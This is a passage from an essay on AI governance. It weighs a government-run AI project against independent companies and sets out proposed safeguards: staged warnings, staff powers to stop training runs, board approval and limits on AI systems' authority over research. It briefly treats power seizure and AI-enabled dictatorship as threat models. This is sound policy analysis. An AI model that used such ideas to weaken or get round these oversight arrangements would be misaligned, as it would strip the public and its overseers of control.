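When an AI company and the government are separate, each can stop the other from doing something dangerous, which Bostrom calls a kind of "dual veto". In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued, and an order from the Commerce Department led the company to take its best models offline. In a national project, Anthropic's chief executive would have worked for the officials he refused, and they could have replaced him. There would have been no independent company to sue them. The Commerce Department would also have found it much harder to act against a project run by the president.

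Aschenbrenner trusts the state's internal checks more than a company's because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long limited American governments, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also points out that the United States does not control its nuclear arsenal by giving several companies their own arsenals.

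His own description of AI dictatorships weakens this argument. *Situational Awareness* warns that a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would have no reason to fear a coup or rebellion. An American president with the only advanced AI might also not need officers who could refuse an illegal order. A chief executive with the same monopoly would be at least as dangerous, but that is a reason to prevent any monopoly, including one run by the state.

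If a government did centralise, Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models almost as good as its best with many private companies, which could adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, since the Manhattan Project was secret even from the vice president. But the government could later change all these rules, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good products to survive.

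Hadshar and Davidson also propose ways to limit a leading company without a merger. One is to require it to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If chips and algorithms each increased it fivefold a year, it would grow 25-fold a year, and a tenfold difference would amount to about nine months of progress. The company could stay ahead, but never by much more than that.

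Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it happens. Several are meant to get warnings to the right people. Developers would report at regular intervals, after every large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings could go to the president through something like CRITIC, a government system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

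Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final decision. Before starting a training run or giving a model access to new systems, developers would have to present evidence that this was safe and get the agreement of a supermajority of the board.

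Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the project's work. Another division would follow foreign AI programmes and plan for emergencies such as the theft of model weights or an attempt to seize power from inside. The project would also develop ways to verify international agreements, and the board would limit how much authority AI systems had over the project's research.

A single project could apply the same safety limits to all its teams without losing ground to a less careful American company. Even so, Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers will learn how to prove very advanced models safe before they learn how to build them, so she expects that the project would have to pause. The board would then have to stop a project the president had created to beat China. She wants Congress to give the board the legal power to do so, but that power would be weak if the president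 could dismiss members who used it.
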